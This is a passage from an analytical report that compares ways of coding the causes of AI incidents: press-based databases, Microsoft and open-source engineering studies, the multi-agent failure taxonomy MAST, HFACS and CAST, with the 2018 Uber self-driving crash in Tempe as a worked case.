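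These sums treat each theme as uniform, but the themes are mixed. Atherton's political theme, for example, includes a malfunction in which the chatbots Gemini and Grok reportedly misidentified a genuine photograph of a graveyard in Iran. Generative AI researchers have widened their schemes to cover both kinds of event. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, by Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, presents a taxonomy of real incidents that runs from failures in design and development to what people later do with a system's output.

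### Why press reports and company tickets give different answers

An event enters the AIID only if somebody outside the company notices the harm, a journalist finds it worth a story, and a submitter or an editor adds it. Hoffmann warns that the database therefore overrepresents incidents that grab attention or touch on current debates. She expects integration harm to be underrepresented compared with misuse, because it is less spectacular. If she is right, this bias alone would mean that the categories cover an even smaller share of the harm AI causes than of the harm the database records.

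Coverage also depends on which incidents the editors look for. At least 15 of the 148 incidents in Atherton's roundup concern Kosovo, because reports of manipulated media around an election there led him to search back through the local press. Nearly all of these are political deepfakes. Without the Kosovo incidents, the upper estimate of coverage for the batch would be 54% instead of 49%. Atherton cautions against reading the roundup's themes as measures of how often harms occur.

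Editors also have to decide what counts as one incident. A faked video of a politician may get its own number. *Lessons for Editors* points out that a popular chatbot that invents facts in a small fraction of its answers may mislead thousands of people. Most of these events never get separate entries. Hoffmann's example of racial bias in COMPAS, a tool American courts used to predict reoffending, involves risk scores for more than 18,000 people. Counting by incident number gives such cases the same weight as a single hoax, which lowers the apparent share of malfunctions.

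The OECD's monitor, which processes news automatically, uses different rules from the AIID. It lists about 19,349 incidents and hazards, more than ten times as many as the AIID. Hazards include events that could have led to harm but did not. Because the rules differ, a coverage figure from one collection may not hold for the other.

Companies select incidents in almost the opposite way. Staff open a ticket when an alarm goes off or a customer complains. Engineers will record a three-hour chatbot outage, but the AIID's editors would not, unless it harmed or nearly harmed people, property or the environment. If a swindler clones a voice to defraud a pensioner, the AIID may list the case while the supplier's engineers see a service running normally. The supplier may hear about the fraud through a separate team that handles abuse, whose records an analyst of service failures might never open.

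Engineering tickets, unlike press reports, contain little misuse. They record wrong settings, overloaded servers and broken connections between components instead, and the three categories don't fit many of these either. At Microsoft, only 14.5% of severe incidents in generative-AI services showed invalid model output. Coverage can therefore be low in both press reports and tickets, for unrelated reasons, so a company that wants to know how useful the categories would be for its own incidents has to measure coverage on its own records.

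A company can estimate this share from a small random sample of its incident tickets. With 200 tickets, the 95% confidence interval extends at most about seven percentage points either side of the estimate, and with 50 it extends at most about fourteen. Fifty tickets would be enough to show whether the categories cover most of the company's incidents or only a small minority.

### Why high coverage can be worthless

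A code can also cover too many incidents to narrow a search much. The MIT labels include a timing field, which records whether the harm arose before or after deployment, and its value is "post-deployment" for 958 of the 988 incidents. An analyst who searches for post-deployment incidents to compare with a new one still has 958 to read, while a search for "Lack of capability or robustness" leaves 253.

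Such a code also makes coders look more reliable than they are. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a trial in which two expert reviewers and eight language models classified ten incidents. All eight models matched the reviewers' agreed answers on the causal fields more often than the reviewers had matched each other before discussion. The three causal fields record whether a human or an AI caused the harm, whether it was intentional, and its timing, but not its technical cause. The trial counted exact matches on these fields and did not correct for chance agreement. If the ten incidents resembled the database as a whole, two coders who assigned timing at random, in the same proportions as the real labels, would agree about 94% of the time.

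Reading specification broadly would give high coverage, but a search for specification failures would return most of the collection. Analysts who compare schemes should therefore check the size of the largest code as well as the coverage. Suppose one scheme codes 90% of incidents but puts 85% under a single heading, while another codes 60% and divides them evenly among six headings. The first has higher coverage, but the second is far more useful for finding similar incidents.

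## Cause codes from software engineering and service operations

In 1992, researchers at IBM published a way to classify software faults by how programmers fixed them. The programmer assigns the code after fixing the fault, so nobody has to guess the cause from its effects. Companies that run AI services have since built lists of causes from their own incident tickets, and researchers have done the same with public bug reports. These lists include mistyped settings, broken connections and badly written prompts, which specification, robustness and assurance cover poorly or not at all.

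### Coding a fault by its repair

In *Orthogonal Defect Classification*, Chillarege, Bhandari and colleagues (1992) gave each fault a trigger and a defect type. The trigger is the condition that exposed the fault, such as heavy load. The defect type is the kind of correction the programmer made, chosen from a list of eight. The programmer also notes whether the faulty part was missing or incorrect.

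| Defect type | What the programmer corrected |
|---|---|
| Function | A significant capability or interface, which requires a formal design change |
| Algorithm | How correctly or efficiently the program does a task, with no design change |
| Interface | How a component calls another or passes data to it |
| Checking | Logic that failed to validate data before using it |
| Assignment | A few lines of code, such as a variable's starting value |
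| Timing/serialization | The management of shared or real-time resources |
| Build/package/merge | A mistake in version control or in combining changes |
| Documentation | Publications or maintenance notes |

IBM's researchers rejected a more obvious code, which asks the programmer at what stage of the project the fault entered. They thought the answers made a good opinion survey but not a measurement, because programmers' conjectures vary widely in accuracy. By contrast, a programmer who has just corrected a starting value knows for certain what was corrected. Specification, robustness and assurance resemble the rejected code, since the analyst must judge where in a system's development the trouble began.

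Analysts, not programmers, then link each defect type to a stage of development. A function defect belongs to high-level design even if testers find it months later, and a timing defect belongs to low-level design. Each type also has an expected pattern over time. Function defects should decline as a product moves from design to testing, while interface defects should peak when engineers first test the components together.

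Chillarege and colleagues tried this on a component with a difficult history. In its last six months, roughly the period of system testing, the number of defects almost doubled and function defects rose to nearly half the total. Function defects are design faults, which should have been rare by then, so the counts suggested reviewing the design again instead of testing more intensively. Because the team already knew the component was troubled when they chose it, the pilot does not show how often the method would raise a false alarm on a healthy one.

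Analysts can use trigger counts to find gaps in testing. If customers mostly hit faults under heavy load and testers seldom did, the testers probably didn't load the system heavily enough. *Test and Development Process Retrospective* (2002) describes a product whose testing had run late. Its analysts used triggers to work out how badly faults had blocked the tests and why, and made nine inferences and recommendations for later releases.

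*What is Orthogonal Defect Classification?*, a page on Chillarege's website, recommends the method for customer issues and trouble tickets as well as for faults that programmers find before release. In the invented case of the translation service whose engineer typed 0.09 instead of 0.90, the repair changes one value, so the defect type is assignment. If assignment defects kept reaching users, the company would look at how it reviews small changes.

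The mistranslated greeting is harder to code. Facebook's statement did not describe the repair, so an outside analyst has nothing to classify. Even an inside investigator might find no suitable type. If the engineers had added more dialect to the training text, none of the eight types would describe that repair, because IBM's programmers repaired code, not training data.

### What caused severe incidents at Microsoft

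Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services*, searched Microsoft's incident records from June 2020 to February 2024 and collected hundreds of thousands linked to generative AI. To study causes, they kept only high-severity incidents with a detailed root-cause analysis and dropped false alarms. Company policy prevented them from publishing how many remained, so readers cannot calculate a margin of error for each cause's share.

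Two of the researchers built the list of causes by open coding, which means devising categories while reading the cases. They used 40% of the incidents to build the list and another 20% to check whether new categories appeared. They then labelled the last 40% separately, and their agreement on root cause had a Cohen's kappa of 0.930.

The kappa of 0.930 overstates the scheme's reliability, because the team labelled in several rounds and adopted the best result. The two researchers were also sorting diagnoses that engineers had already written, whereas CSET's annotators had to infer causes from press reports. The figure therefore does not suggest that outside coders could apply the same list equally well.

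Chen and colleagues gave each incident one cause:

| Cause | Share | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure | 27.2% | Hardware maintenance, such as worn-out processors (17.8%), networks (4.7%), storage (4.7%) |
| Configuration | 24.5% | Wrong settings (13.1%), updates that conflict with other components or versions (6.4%), missing or overly rigid settings (5.0%) |
| Code bug | 21.5% | Failure to validate data for the model (6.7%), mishandled errors (6.3%), faults across several components (6.3%), content filters (2.2%) |
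| External usage | 14.1% | A customer uses the service incorrectly |
| Operation error | 12.7% | Staff introduce an outdated component or use expired credentials |

One passage of the paper puts code bugs at 22.5%, but the five shares add up to 100% only with 21.5%.

The subtypes are narrow enough to suggest what to change. In one configuration incident, engineers set up far fewer copies of a model than the service needed during maintenance, which degraded performance, so the process to examine is the company's check on settings. In one code bug, the file-upload software accepted a malformed dataset and passed it on to other parts of the service, so the process to examine is the validation of uploads.

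Some boundaries between cause codes are still unclear. Chen and colleagues reproduce an automated alert that contains the words "a configuration issue is preventing authentication" and lists expired secret keys as the cause. Under their definitions, expired credentials are an operation error, so an analyst who searched only for incidents coded as configuration issues would miss this one.

### The same symptom from different causes

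Chen and colleagues coded symptoms separately from causes. Degraded performance was the main symptom in 49.8% of the incidents and failed deployment in 35.7%. The remaining 14.5% had invalid output, either poor responses (10.7%) or content-filter errors that let harmful text through or blocked harmless text (3.8%).

A faulty processor, a wrong setting or a code defect can each make a model that otherwise works produce gibberish. An outside analyst assigning a cause code sees only the gibberish and may reasonably call it a robustness failure, but the engineer needs to know whether to replace a processor or correct a setting.

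The Microsoft shares also give a rough idea of what share of a company's incident tickets the three AI categories could cover. Robustness would fit the incidents caused by external usage, because they involve unexpected input, and those caused by code that failed to reject bad data. Assurance might fit the faulty content filters, because filters are a means of control. Together these make up 23.0% of the incidents. CSET v0 defines robustness to include failures caused by a system's surroundings, so a coder who read the definition broadly could add all the infrastructure incidents (27.2%) and reach 50.2%. The added coverage would be of little use to engineers, because worn-out processors and customers' badly formed queries would have the same label.

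### A scheme for the software that runs the models

A second group at Microsoft used a shorter list of causes. In *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services*, Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu (2025) coded all 156 severe incidents from April to June 2025 on a platform that serves language models to customers. Inference engines, the software that loads a trained model and computes its answers, caused 94 of them (about 60%). Infrastructure caused 31 (20%), model configuration 25 (16%) and operational failures 6 (4%).

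Chen and colleagues report no figure comparable to the 60%, and it does not show that what breaks has changed. Timeouts make up about 40% of the engine failures and exhausted resources 29%, and the rest include crashes and latency spikes. Chen and colleagues would treat slow responses as a symptom and look for the cause. A timeout can come from too little hardware, a bad setting or a bug, so "inference engine, timeout" narrows the search to one component but does not establish what went wrong in it.

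Finding the fault behind such a symptom is hard to automate. Scheinert, Becker and colleagues (2026) deliberately introduced faults into a language-model service and tested 24 automated diagnosis methods. They concluded in *Beyond Microservices* that existing tools do not carry over from ordinary web services.

Configuration errors also account for more of the 156 incidents than the 25 (16%) that Ranganathan and colleagues classify as model-configuration failures. They put misconfigured deployment templates, which control how a model is installed, under infrastructure, and misconfigured alerts under operational failures. Their percentages correspond to about eight incidents with faulty templates and one with faulty alerts. Including these brings the total to about 34 incidents, or 22%, which is much closer to the 24.5% that Chen and colleagues found.

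When an incident had more than one cause, Chen and colleagues chose the category most prominent in the engineers' discussions. Ranganathan and colleagues chose the cause that appeared earliest in the incident summary, so their code could depend on how an engineer had ordered the sentences.

Ranganathan and colleagues also checked their labels. Five engineers labelled about 31 incidents each, and the team then independently relabelled a random sample of 31. They report about 90% agreement and a kappa of 0.89, but these figures are slightly inconsistent. Given how often each label occurs in this collection, chance agreement is about 43%, so 28 matches out of 31 (90%) would give a kappa of 0.83, and 29 matches (94%) would give 0.89.

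Even if the 31 incidents had been spread equally over the four codes, 28 matches would give a kappa of only about 0.87. The labels therefore probably matched on 29 incidents, and "about 90%" is a loose rounding. The sample is too small for the difference between 28 and 29 matches to matter much, since the reported 95% confidence interval for kappa runs from 0.75 to 1.00.

### Bugs inside inference engines

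*A First Look at Bugs in LLM Inference Engines* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) identifies 28 root causes, in five groups, for 929 bugs collected from the public issue pages of five open-source engines. The largest group is faulty functionality, such as a wrongly implemented algorithm, with 432 cases. Incompatible environments account for 301, configuration for 242, input and output for 41, and resource management for 37.

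The reported 23% for configuration cases is a share of the 1,053 cause labels, which outnumber the 929 bugs because one bug can have several causes. The 242 configuration cases would be 26% of the bugs, provided that no bug has two configuration labels.

The configuration group is also broader than its name, since only 105 of its cases are actual misconfiguration. The others include 65 in which the engine could not handle a particular model, 39 in which it mismanaged simultaneous work, and 13 of missing or outdated documentation. Even some of the 105 are faults in the engine's own code. In one, DeepSpeed failed to split a model under a setting meant for that purpose. Liu and colleagues discarded reports in which the user had misused an engine, so their data probably excludes operators' typing errors. At Microsoft, a configuration issue usually meant that staff had chosen a wrong value, so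 the 24.5% and 26% figures cover different faults.

The bugs also show that a model's outward behaviour can badly mislead an analyst assigning cause codes. In 122 cases the visible result was unexpected output, such as garbled characters, incoherent text or endless repetition. Two engines gave wrong answers that retraining the model would not have fixed. In vLLM, the developers had made an error in the calculation of each word's position. In the other, a user had converted the model at one numerical precision and run it with the engine set to another.

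Liu and colleagues built the list from half of the bugs and measured agreement on the other half. Kappa for root causes was 0.873, and no new category was needed. That is better evidence for the list than agreement on the bugs used to build it, although both coders had helped to create the categories.

### Separate codes for prompts and parsers

Faults can occur in more places in an agent, because it lets a language model choose actions and call tools. In *When Agents Fail*, Islam, Ayon and colleagues (2026) labelled 1,268 posts and code samples about bugs in agents, most of them from the programmers' forum Stack Overflow and the code-hosting site GitHub. They recorded each bug's type, root cause, effect and the component where it began in separate fields.

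A prompting bug is a missing part of the prompt or a wrong instruction to the model. Prompting bugs account for 6.3% of the bugs on Stack Overflow and 5.6% on GitHub. A parsing bug occurs when other software cannot read the model's output because the format differs from what the programmer expected. Parsing bugs make up 3.6% on Stack Overflow but only 0.5% on GitHub, perhaps because GitHub projects are further along and their developers have already fixed these bugs. Configuration bugs are more common than either, at 18.1% on Stack Overflow and 16.7% on GitHub.

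The root-cause field divides prompt faults further. Suppose an airline's assistant receives a standing instruction with a slot for the customer's fare rules. If a programming error leaves the slot empty, the cause is "prompt orchestration", and a programmer must correct the code that fills it. If the slot works but the instruction omits what the model should do when the rules don't cover a case, the cause is "prompt specification", and somebody must rewrite the instruction. The second fault is close to a specification failure in the narrow sense of the DeepMind scheme, since the designers wrote down something other than what they wanted.

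Agreement between Islam and colleagues' two annotators was only slight when they began labelling the Stack Overflow posts and moderate after 30% of them. They discussed their disagreements at each stage and finished with kappas of 0.93 for bug type and 0.95 for root cause. On GitHub issues, which they labelled afterwards, kappa for root cause was 0.71. A company that used the same codes without the discussions should probably expect agreement closer to the early levels.

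Coders' accuracy depends as much on the evidence they have as on their training. The team also built an agent to assign the labels and compared it with a human annotator on posts from another forum, run by the AI company Hugging Face. Given only the title and body of a post, the agent matched 39.4% of the human's labels. With the replies, including those that the annotator had marked as solutions, it matched 59.3%. The models were from 2025, and newer ones may do better. But the improvement came from information that appears only after somebody has solved the problem, which outside coders of AI incidents seldom get.

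### Where three common faults end up

The schemes differ most on faults that are hard to code as specification, robustness or assurance. The table shows how five of the schemes code a wrong setting, a broken connection between components and a faulty prompt.

| Scheme | Configuration error | Integration bug | Prompt fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chillarege and colleagues | Assignment, if the repair changes a value | Interface | No code |
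| Chen and colleagues | Configuration | Cross-system bug, under code bugs | External usage, if a customer wrote the prompt |
| Ranganathan and colleagues | Infrastructure, model configuration or operational | No separate code | No code |
| Liu and colleagues | Configuration, if the engine mishandled the setting | Misused API or incompatible version | No code |
| Islam and colleagues | Configuration bug | Argument bug or parsing bug | Prompting bug |

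An API is the set of calls through which one program uses another, and an argument bug is a call with arguments in the wrong form or number. Islam and colleagues can therefore distinguish an agent that sent a badly formed request to a tool from one whose answer the receiving software could not read. Ranganathan and colleagues, who studied the service that runs the model rather than the applications that customers build on it, cannot make this distinction.

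No single code on these lists fully describes a prompt edit. When a company changes its own assistant's standing instructions and the answers get worse, the edit resembles a configuration update, because staff changed a stored text and can restore the old one. A configuration code would record that change but not why the new wording made the answers worse, which nobody can verify by comparing a value with its permitted range. The code for a prompting bug records that the wording was at fault, but it does not distinguish a recent edit from a prompt that was always bad. An investigator inside the company would want to record both the recent change and the fault in the text.

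### Failures that produce no alarm

All these lists depend on somebody noticing a fault and opening a ticket or a bug report. At Microsoft, people reported 38.3% of the generative-AI incidents before any monitor did, compared with 13.7% for other cloud services. Chen and colleagues attribute part of the gap to immature monitoring, and note that users often had to report invalid output.

Wu (2026), in *When Errors Become Narratives*, studied what happens when nobody notices for a while. The subject was Wu's own personal-assistant system, which runs about 40 scheduled jobs and sends the results to its owner as messages. Between 9 April and 2 June 2026, Wu documented 22 incidents in which the system had failed while every automated indicator reported that it was healthy. They lasted from 13 hours to 60 days. Wu grouped them by how the error escaped notice:

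- In 1 incident, with six related events, the logic was sound but the operating environment behaved in an unforeseen way.
- In 4, the code relied on an assumption about its inputs or installation that was false.
- In 5, some layer of the software discarded the error or removed the details that explained it.
- In 4, a failure turned into plausible but false content, in most cases written by a language model.
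- In 8, somebody had left out an operational step, or the diagnostic tools themselves were blocked.

One of the fabrications began with a malformed character in text the system had collected. The character cut short a request to a language model, which returned an error. A logging mistake sent the error messages to the file that the next stage read as research notes. The model at that stage turned the error codes into a confident analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis", which the system delivered as a routine report. The most important fix was a single instruction that sent diagnostic messages to a different output.

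A reader of the false report would call it a hallucination, and an incident coder might file it under robustness because the model received abnormal input. Neither label identifies the logging mistake. Wu first sorted the incidents by the file or job that failed, but discarded that draft because the same mechanism kept recurring in unrelated jobs. With incidents classified by mechanism, one check could guard against the fault everywhere.

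People reading the output discovered about 70% of the failures, while the system's 4,286 unit tests found almost none. The second result is weak evidence about the tests, because the collection includes only silent failures and a failure caught by a test would not have been silent. The study covers one system, and Wu classified the incidents with an AI collaborator and no independent annotators. It is better evidence that these mechanisms exist than of what share of failures each accounts for.

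### "Specification" in the taxonomy of multi-agent failures

Some systems divide a task among several agents that exchange messages. The best-known list of these systems' failures is the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST), which Cemri and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, introduced in 2025. According to *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), it organises 1,642 traces, or records of agents at work, from seven frameworks into 14 failure modes. Wu reports that MAST's annotators agreed with a kappa of 0.88.

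The modes fall into three categories, which *LumiMAS* (2025) lists as specification issues, inter-agent misalignment, and verification or termination deficiencies. Readers who know the vocabulary of AI safety could easily misread the first two names.

In MAST, a specification is the task description or role that an agent receives. One of the modes under specification issues is "disobey task specification", which *LumiMAS* describes as a failure to keep to the task's constraints or requirements. If a user asks for a 200-word summary and the agent writes 900 words, MAST classes this as a specification issue, even though the instruction was exactly what the user wanted. Under the narrow reading of the DeepMind category, a specification failure occurs only when the agent follows an instruction or objective that leaves out something the user cares about. The two failures need different remedies,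 since rewriting a clear instruction may not help if the agent ignores it.

*The Ineliminable Anchor* and *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) both replace the category's earlier, confusing name with "system design issues". An analyst who searches papers or incident files for "specification" may therefore miss the newer MAST labels and collect the older ones by mistake.

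"Misalignment" is similarly ambiguous. In AI safety it usually means that a system pursues the wrong goals. *ToMAS* (2026) defines MAST's inter-agent misalignment as a coordination failure caused by agents not correctly tracking or interpreting each other's roles, knowledge or intentions. Two agents can share the right goal and still fail in this way, for instance if one withholds a fact that the other needs.

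The 14 modes do not fit every case. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* reports a case that no single mode matched cleanly, in which agents seeking consensus settled on a midpoint. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) proposes a newer taxonomy that allows several labels per failure, because causes can interact.

Wu points out that MAST and the production study cover different events. MAST's traces come from benchmark tasks, where a wrong answer or an unfinished job is usually visible. In a running service, a skipped deployment step can keep a task from reaching an agent, even if the agent completes every task it receives.

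### What the engineering codes leave out

Chen and colleagues have no cause code for the model itself, so they had to put every incident with poor output in their collection under infrastructure, configuration, code, usage or operations. Islam and colleagues have a "model bug" code, but it means that a developer asked a model for something it cannot do, such as an image from a text-only chat model. Neither list has a code for cases where a model gave a harmful answer despite running correctly, with sound settings and a clear prompt.

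The invented citations in legal and other formal records show why this matters. Some may come from a faulty prompt or a disconnected search tool, which analysts could identify with the engineering codes. In other cases, the service may have returned a fluent answer on time and reported no error. The developer needs to know whether training rewarded confident guesses over admissions of ignorance or the question was too unlike anything in the training data. The first would be a specification problem that calls for changing the reward, and the second a robustness problem that calls for broader training data.

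Wu's false report leaves a similar question open. The corrected logging closes one route for error messages to reach the model. But a model that turns error messages into an industry analysis might do the same with other corrupted input, and a code for the logging fault does not record that tendency. Wu also added instructions against fabrication to the prompts, while arguing that the model had behaved as expected from its training.

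The engineering lists also have no code for harm caused by a service that is working. Amazon's résumé tool and Starbucks's scheduling software could have hurt people even if the first rated every applicant on time and the second ran without an outage. Engineers record misuse in tickets mainly when it burdens the service. In one of the Microsoft incidents, a malicious user got round a limit on images per request, and the engineers responded because it affected their system.

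## Cause codes from safety science for organisational causes

An engineering code can record that a setting was wrong, but not why nobody checked it before it went live. The reason is often an organisational cause, which is a decision, practice or gap in management, staffing, review or regulation that contributed to an incident. Safety scientists, who study accidents in fields such as aviation and nuclear power, have two well-known methods for finding such causes. The Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS) gives analysts a fixed list of codes. Causal Analysis based on System Theory (CAST) instead gives investigators questions to ask about everyone who had some control over the system.

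### The four levels of HFACS

HFACS is based on a model that the psychologist James Reason published in 1990. Reason separated active failures, such as a pilot's mistake just before a crash, from latent failures, such as poor training, which can go unnoticed for years. People often picture his model as slices of Swiss cheese, where each slice is a level of the organisation, each hole is a failure at that level, and an accident happens when the holes line up.

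Shappell and Wiegmann (2000), in *The Human Factors Analysis and Classification System*, praised Reason's Swiss cheese model but objected that it never defined the holes, which left investigators with little guidance. They drew up a list of holes from more than 300 US naval aviation accidents, then refined it with data from other armed services and civil agencies.

| Level | Categories |
|---|---|
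| Unsafe acts | Skill-based errors, decision errors, perceptual errors, routine violations, exceptional violations |
| Preconditions for unsafe acts | Adverse mental states, adverse physiological states, physical or mental limitations, poor crew coordination, lack of personal readiness |
| Unsafe supervision | Inadequate supervision, planned inappropriate operations, failure to correct a known problem, supervisory violations |
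| Organisational influences | Resource management, organisational climate, operational process |

An analyst starts with the unsafe act and looks for causes at each higher level. In 1982, an airliner crashed into the Potomac River near Washington after the captain dismissed the first officer's repeated warnings about the engine instruments and took off in icing conditions. The take-off fits the code "decision error", and the breakdown between the two pilots fits "poor crew coordination". Shappell and Wiegmann suggest also asking whether the airline should have paired those two pilots. If not, the pairing would be a "planned inappropriate operation". The official accident report did not specifically address that question, so a coder who had only the report could not assign that code, although other training and staffing problems did come to light.

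Analysts can use some codes to decide where to look next. A routine violation is a habit that people in authority tolerate, like driving slightly over the speed limit. Because the definition includes that tolerance, an analyst who finds a routine violation must look for the supervisors who failed to enforce the rule. An exceptional violation is out of character and nobody in authority condones it, so an analyst learns little about management from it.

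Because the list is fixed, analysts can count codes across accidents and check whether a training programme reduced the errors it targeted. By 2000, analysts had applied HFACS to about 1,000 military aviation accidents, and *A Human Error Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* (Wiegmann and Shappell, 2001) extended it to airlines.

### How a CAST investigation works

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, developed CAST from her theory that accidents happen when the people and machines that control a system fail to keep it within safe limits. These controllers can be pilots, autopilots, managers or regulators. Each one acts on the level below, receives feedback about the results, and relies on a model of the system's state that can be wrong or out of date.

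An investigator using CAST goes through roughly these steps:

1. Define the loss, and the dangerous state of the system that led to it.
2. Draw the control structure, showing who controls whom and what feedback each controller receives.
3. For each controller, establish what it was responsible for, what it did, what it knew, and why the action seemed right at the time.
4. Look for problems that cross the whole structure, such as missing feedback or two controllers who each thought the other was in charge.
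5. Recommend changes to the structure.

Asking why an action seemed right guards against hindsight bias, blame and "root cause seduction", the belief that each accident has one root cause. MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture notes *Analyzing Accidents and Incidents with CAST* warn against all three. Investigators who believe there is one root cause usually settle on an operator's error or a technical fault. They then fix the symptom, and the same accident happens again.

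*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) reports that investigators have used CAST on the Boeing 737 MAX, the Fukushima nuclear disaster and the 2008 financial crisis. A CAST investigation produces an explanation with recommendations, which are harder to count than codes. An analyst who wanted to compare 50 CAST investigations would first have to sort their findings into categories.

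### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was using to test self-driving software struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The operator, an Uber employee, sat in the driver's seat to supervise the software. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated, and its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), gives enough detail to test all three schemes.

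The car's radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact. The software classified her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, but never as a pedestrian. Whenever the classification changed, the software discarded the record of where she had been, so it could not work out that she was crossing the road. Its design also did not account for people crossing away from a crosswalk. It did not predict a collision until 1.2 seconds before impact.

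By then, only emergency braking could have helped. Uber's engineers worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently, so they had programmed a one-second pause before any emergency braking. They expected the operator to take over during the pause, but the car did not alert her when it began. After the pause, the software would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision. Braking hard could no longer do so, so 0.2 seconds before impact the software sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The car hit the woman at 39 mph.

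Uber had also disabled Volvo's collision warning and automatic braking whenever Uber's software was driving. The two companies' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes had no rule for choosing between two sets of commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the woman's movements. Its system avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three, although the simulation assumed the sensors worked perfectly.

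According to records from a video service, the operator's account was streaming a television show throughout the trip. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards where she had put her phone. She looked down about six seconds before the crash and up about one second before it. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice the woman and start to respond.

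Until autumn 2017, Uber put two operators in each test car. After a new tablet made it easier to take notes on the software's behaviour, Uber switched to one operator per car, which let it run more cars. Cameras filmed the operators, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings. Uber's self-driving division had no safety department, and its head of operations also served as safety manager, despite having no experience in safety management.

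Arizona did not ask companies that tested with a person in the car to apply for permission or submit a safety plan. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety agency, encouraged developers to submit safety self-assessments but did not require or evaluate them.

The NTSB found that the probable cause of Uber's fatal 2018 test-vehicle crash in Tempe, Arizona, was that the operator, distracted by her phone, failed to monitor the road and the software. It listed Uber's weak risk assessment and oversight as contributing factors, along with Arizona's insufficient oversight and the pedestrian's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs. A database with room for one cause per incident would record only the operator's distraction.

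### Coding the crash with the three categories

An analyst could justify all three categories. Robustness fits because the software could not handle a pedestrian pushing a bicycle across the middle of a block. But this was an ordinary event on that route, which Uber's cars had driven about 50,000 times. Operators told the NTSB that they routinely encountered people crossing outside crosswalks.

Specification fits at least as well, even on the narrow reading, because what Uber built differed from what it wanted. The engineers had left such people out of the design, and their braking rule did nothing to make a crash less severe when the car could no longer avoid it.

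It is less certain whether the assurance code applies. The missing alert during the one-second pause suggests that the operator could not adequately control the car, but a strict coder would reply that an attentive operator could have stopped the car without an alert.

These codes lead to useful repairs. After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's history when it reclassified the object, and to expect people to cross anywhere. It also removed the one-second pause, allowed the car to brake even if it could not avoid a crash, and left Volvo's safety systems on. In Uber's own simulation of the crash, the new software began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and stopped the car in time.

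The three categories might therefore be enough if the only aim were to prevent the same crash. However, none of the NTSB's six recommendations was for a change to the software, partly because Uber had already made these changes. The NTSB asked Uber to finish setting up a safety management system, Arizona to require applications for testing and have experts review them, and NHTSA to make its self-assessments compulsory and evaluate them. It also asked an association of state motor vehicle agencies to tell other states about the crash and urge them to review applications too.

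### Coding the crash with HFACS

HFACS covers the people in the car and the company well.

| Finding | Likely code | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| The operator watched her phone | Routine violation | Exceptional violation |
| She became complacent about the software | Adverse mental state | None |
| Supervisors rarely watched the recordings | Inadequate supervision | Operational process |
| Uber went from two operators to one | Resource management | Planned inappropriate operations |
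| Uber had no safety department or safety plan | Operational process | Organisational climate |

Whether a violation is coded as routine or exceptional matters because only a routine violation directs the analyst to the supervisors. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy. It retrained nine and dismissed nine, which suggests that managers did not tolerate the habit. But they seldom checked for it, which made the policy easy to break routinely.

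An HFACS analyst would probably recommend closer monitoring of operators, a second person in the car and an independent safety department. Uber introduced all of these after the crash, including a camera system that sounds a chime when the driver looks away for several seconds. The organisational-level codes would also lead the analyst to recommend a safety management system, as the NTSB did to Uber.

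The software's mistakes are much harder to code because they are not a person's unsafe acts. The nearest code is resource management, which includes badly designed equipment, but using it would put the discarded tracking history under the same code as the staffing decision. HFACS also has no code for Arizona or NHTSA, because it stops at the company's senior management.

### The questions CAST would raise

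To use CAST, an investigator would draw a structure with the car at the bottom and the federal government at the top. The last column of this table gives examples of questions the investigator would ask next.

| Controller | What it did | Why that may have seemed right | What to ask next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software engineers | Delayed emergency braking and disabled Volvo's system | False alarms were a danger, the radars interfered with each other, and an operator was there to take over | What did they know about how attentive operators were? |
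| Operator | Watched her phone | She had completed the route 73 times in self-driving mode | How often had the software needed her help? |
| Supervisors | Rarely checked the recordings | They usually did so only after someone reported a violation, and nobody had reported her | Who would notice a violation in a car with one person? |
| Managers | Removed the second operator | The tablet had simplified the job, and Uber could test more cars | Did they review the braking design first? |
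| Arizona | Required no application | The car had a person in the driver's seat, like any other | What would have told the state that a test was unsafe? |
| NHTSA | Left self-assessments voluntary | States traditionally oversee drivers | Who oversees a car that software drives and a person supervises? |

The table shows a circular reliance that separate codes would hide. The engineers relied on the operator to handle emergencies, and the operator relied on the software to drive. Managers then removed the second operator, who might have noticed if either failed. Uber also encouraged operators to report colleagues who broke the rules, but once each car had a single operator, no colleague was there to see violations. The NTSB similarly found the loss of the second operator more significant because the software's design had already removed other safeguards.

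A CAST analysis could extend beyond Uber and its regulators. The median next to the crash site had a brick pattern that looked like a path, although signs prohibited pedestrians from crossing there. The city of Tempe later replaced the bricks with rocks. An investigator who included the road in the control structure would ask why the city built what looked like a crossing and then prohibited people from using it.

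The next table shows which changes each scheme would probably have led to.

| Change | Three categories | HFACS | CAST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software keeps an object's history and expects people to cross anywhere | Yes | No | Yes |
| Car brakes even if it cannot avoid the crash | Yes | No | Yes |
| Cameras alert operators who look away | Only with an assurance code | Yes | Yes |
| Uber restores the second operator | No | Yes | Yes |
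| Uber sets up a safety management system | No | Yes | Yes |
| Arizona reviews applications to test | No | No | Yes |
| NHTSA requires and evaluates self-assessments | No | No | Yes |

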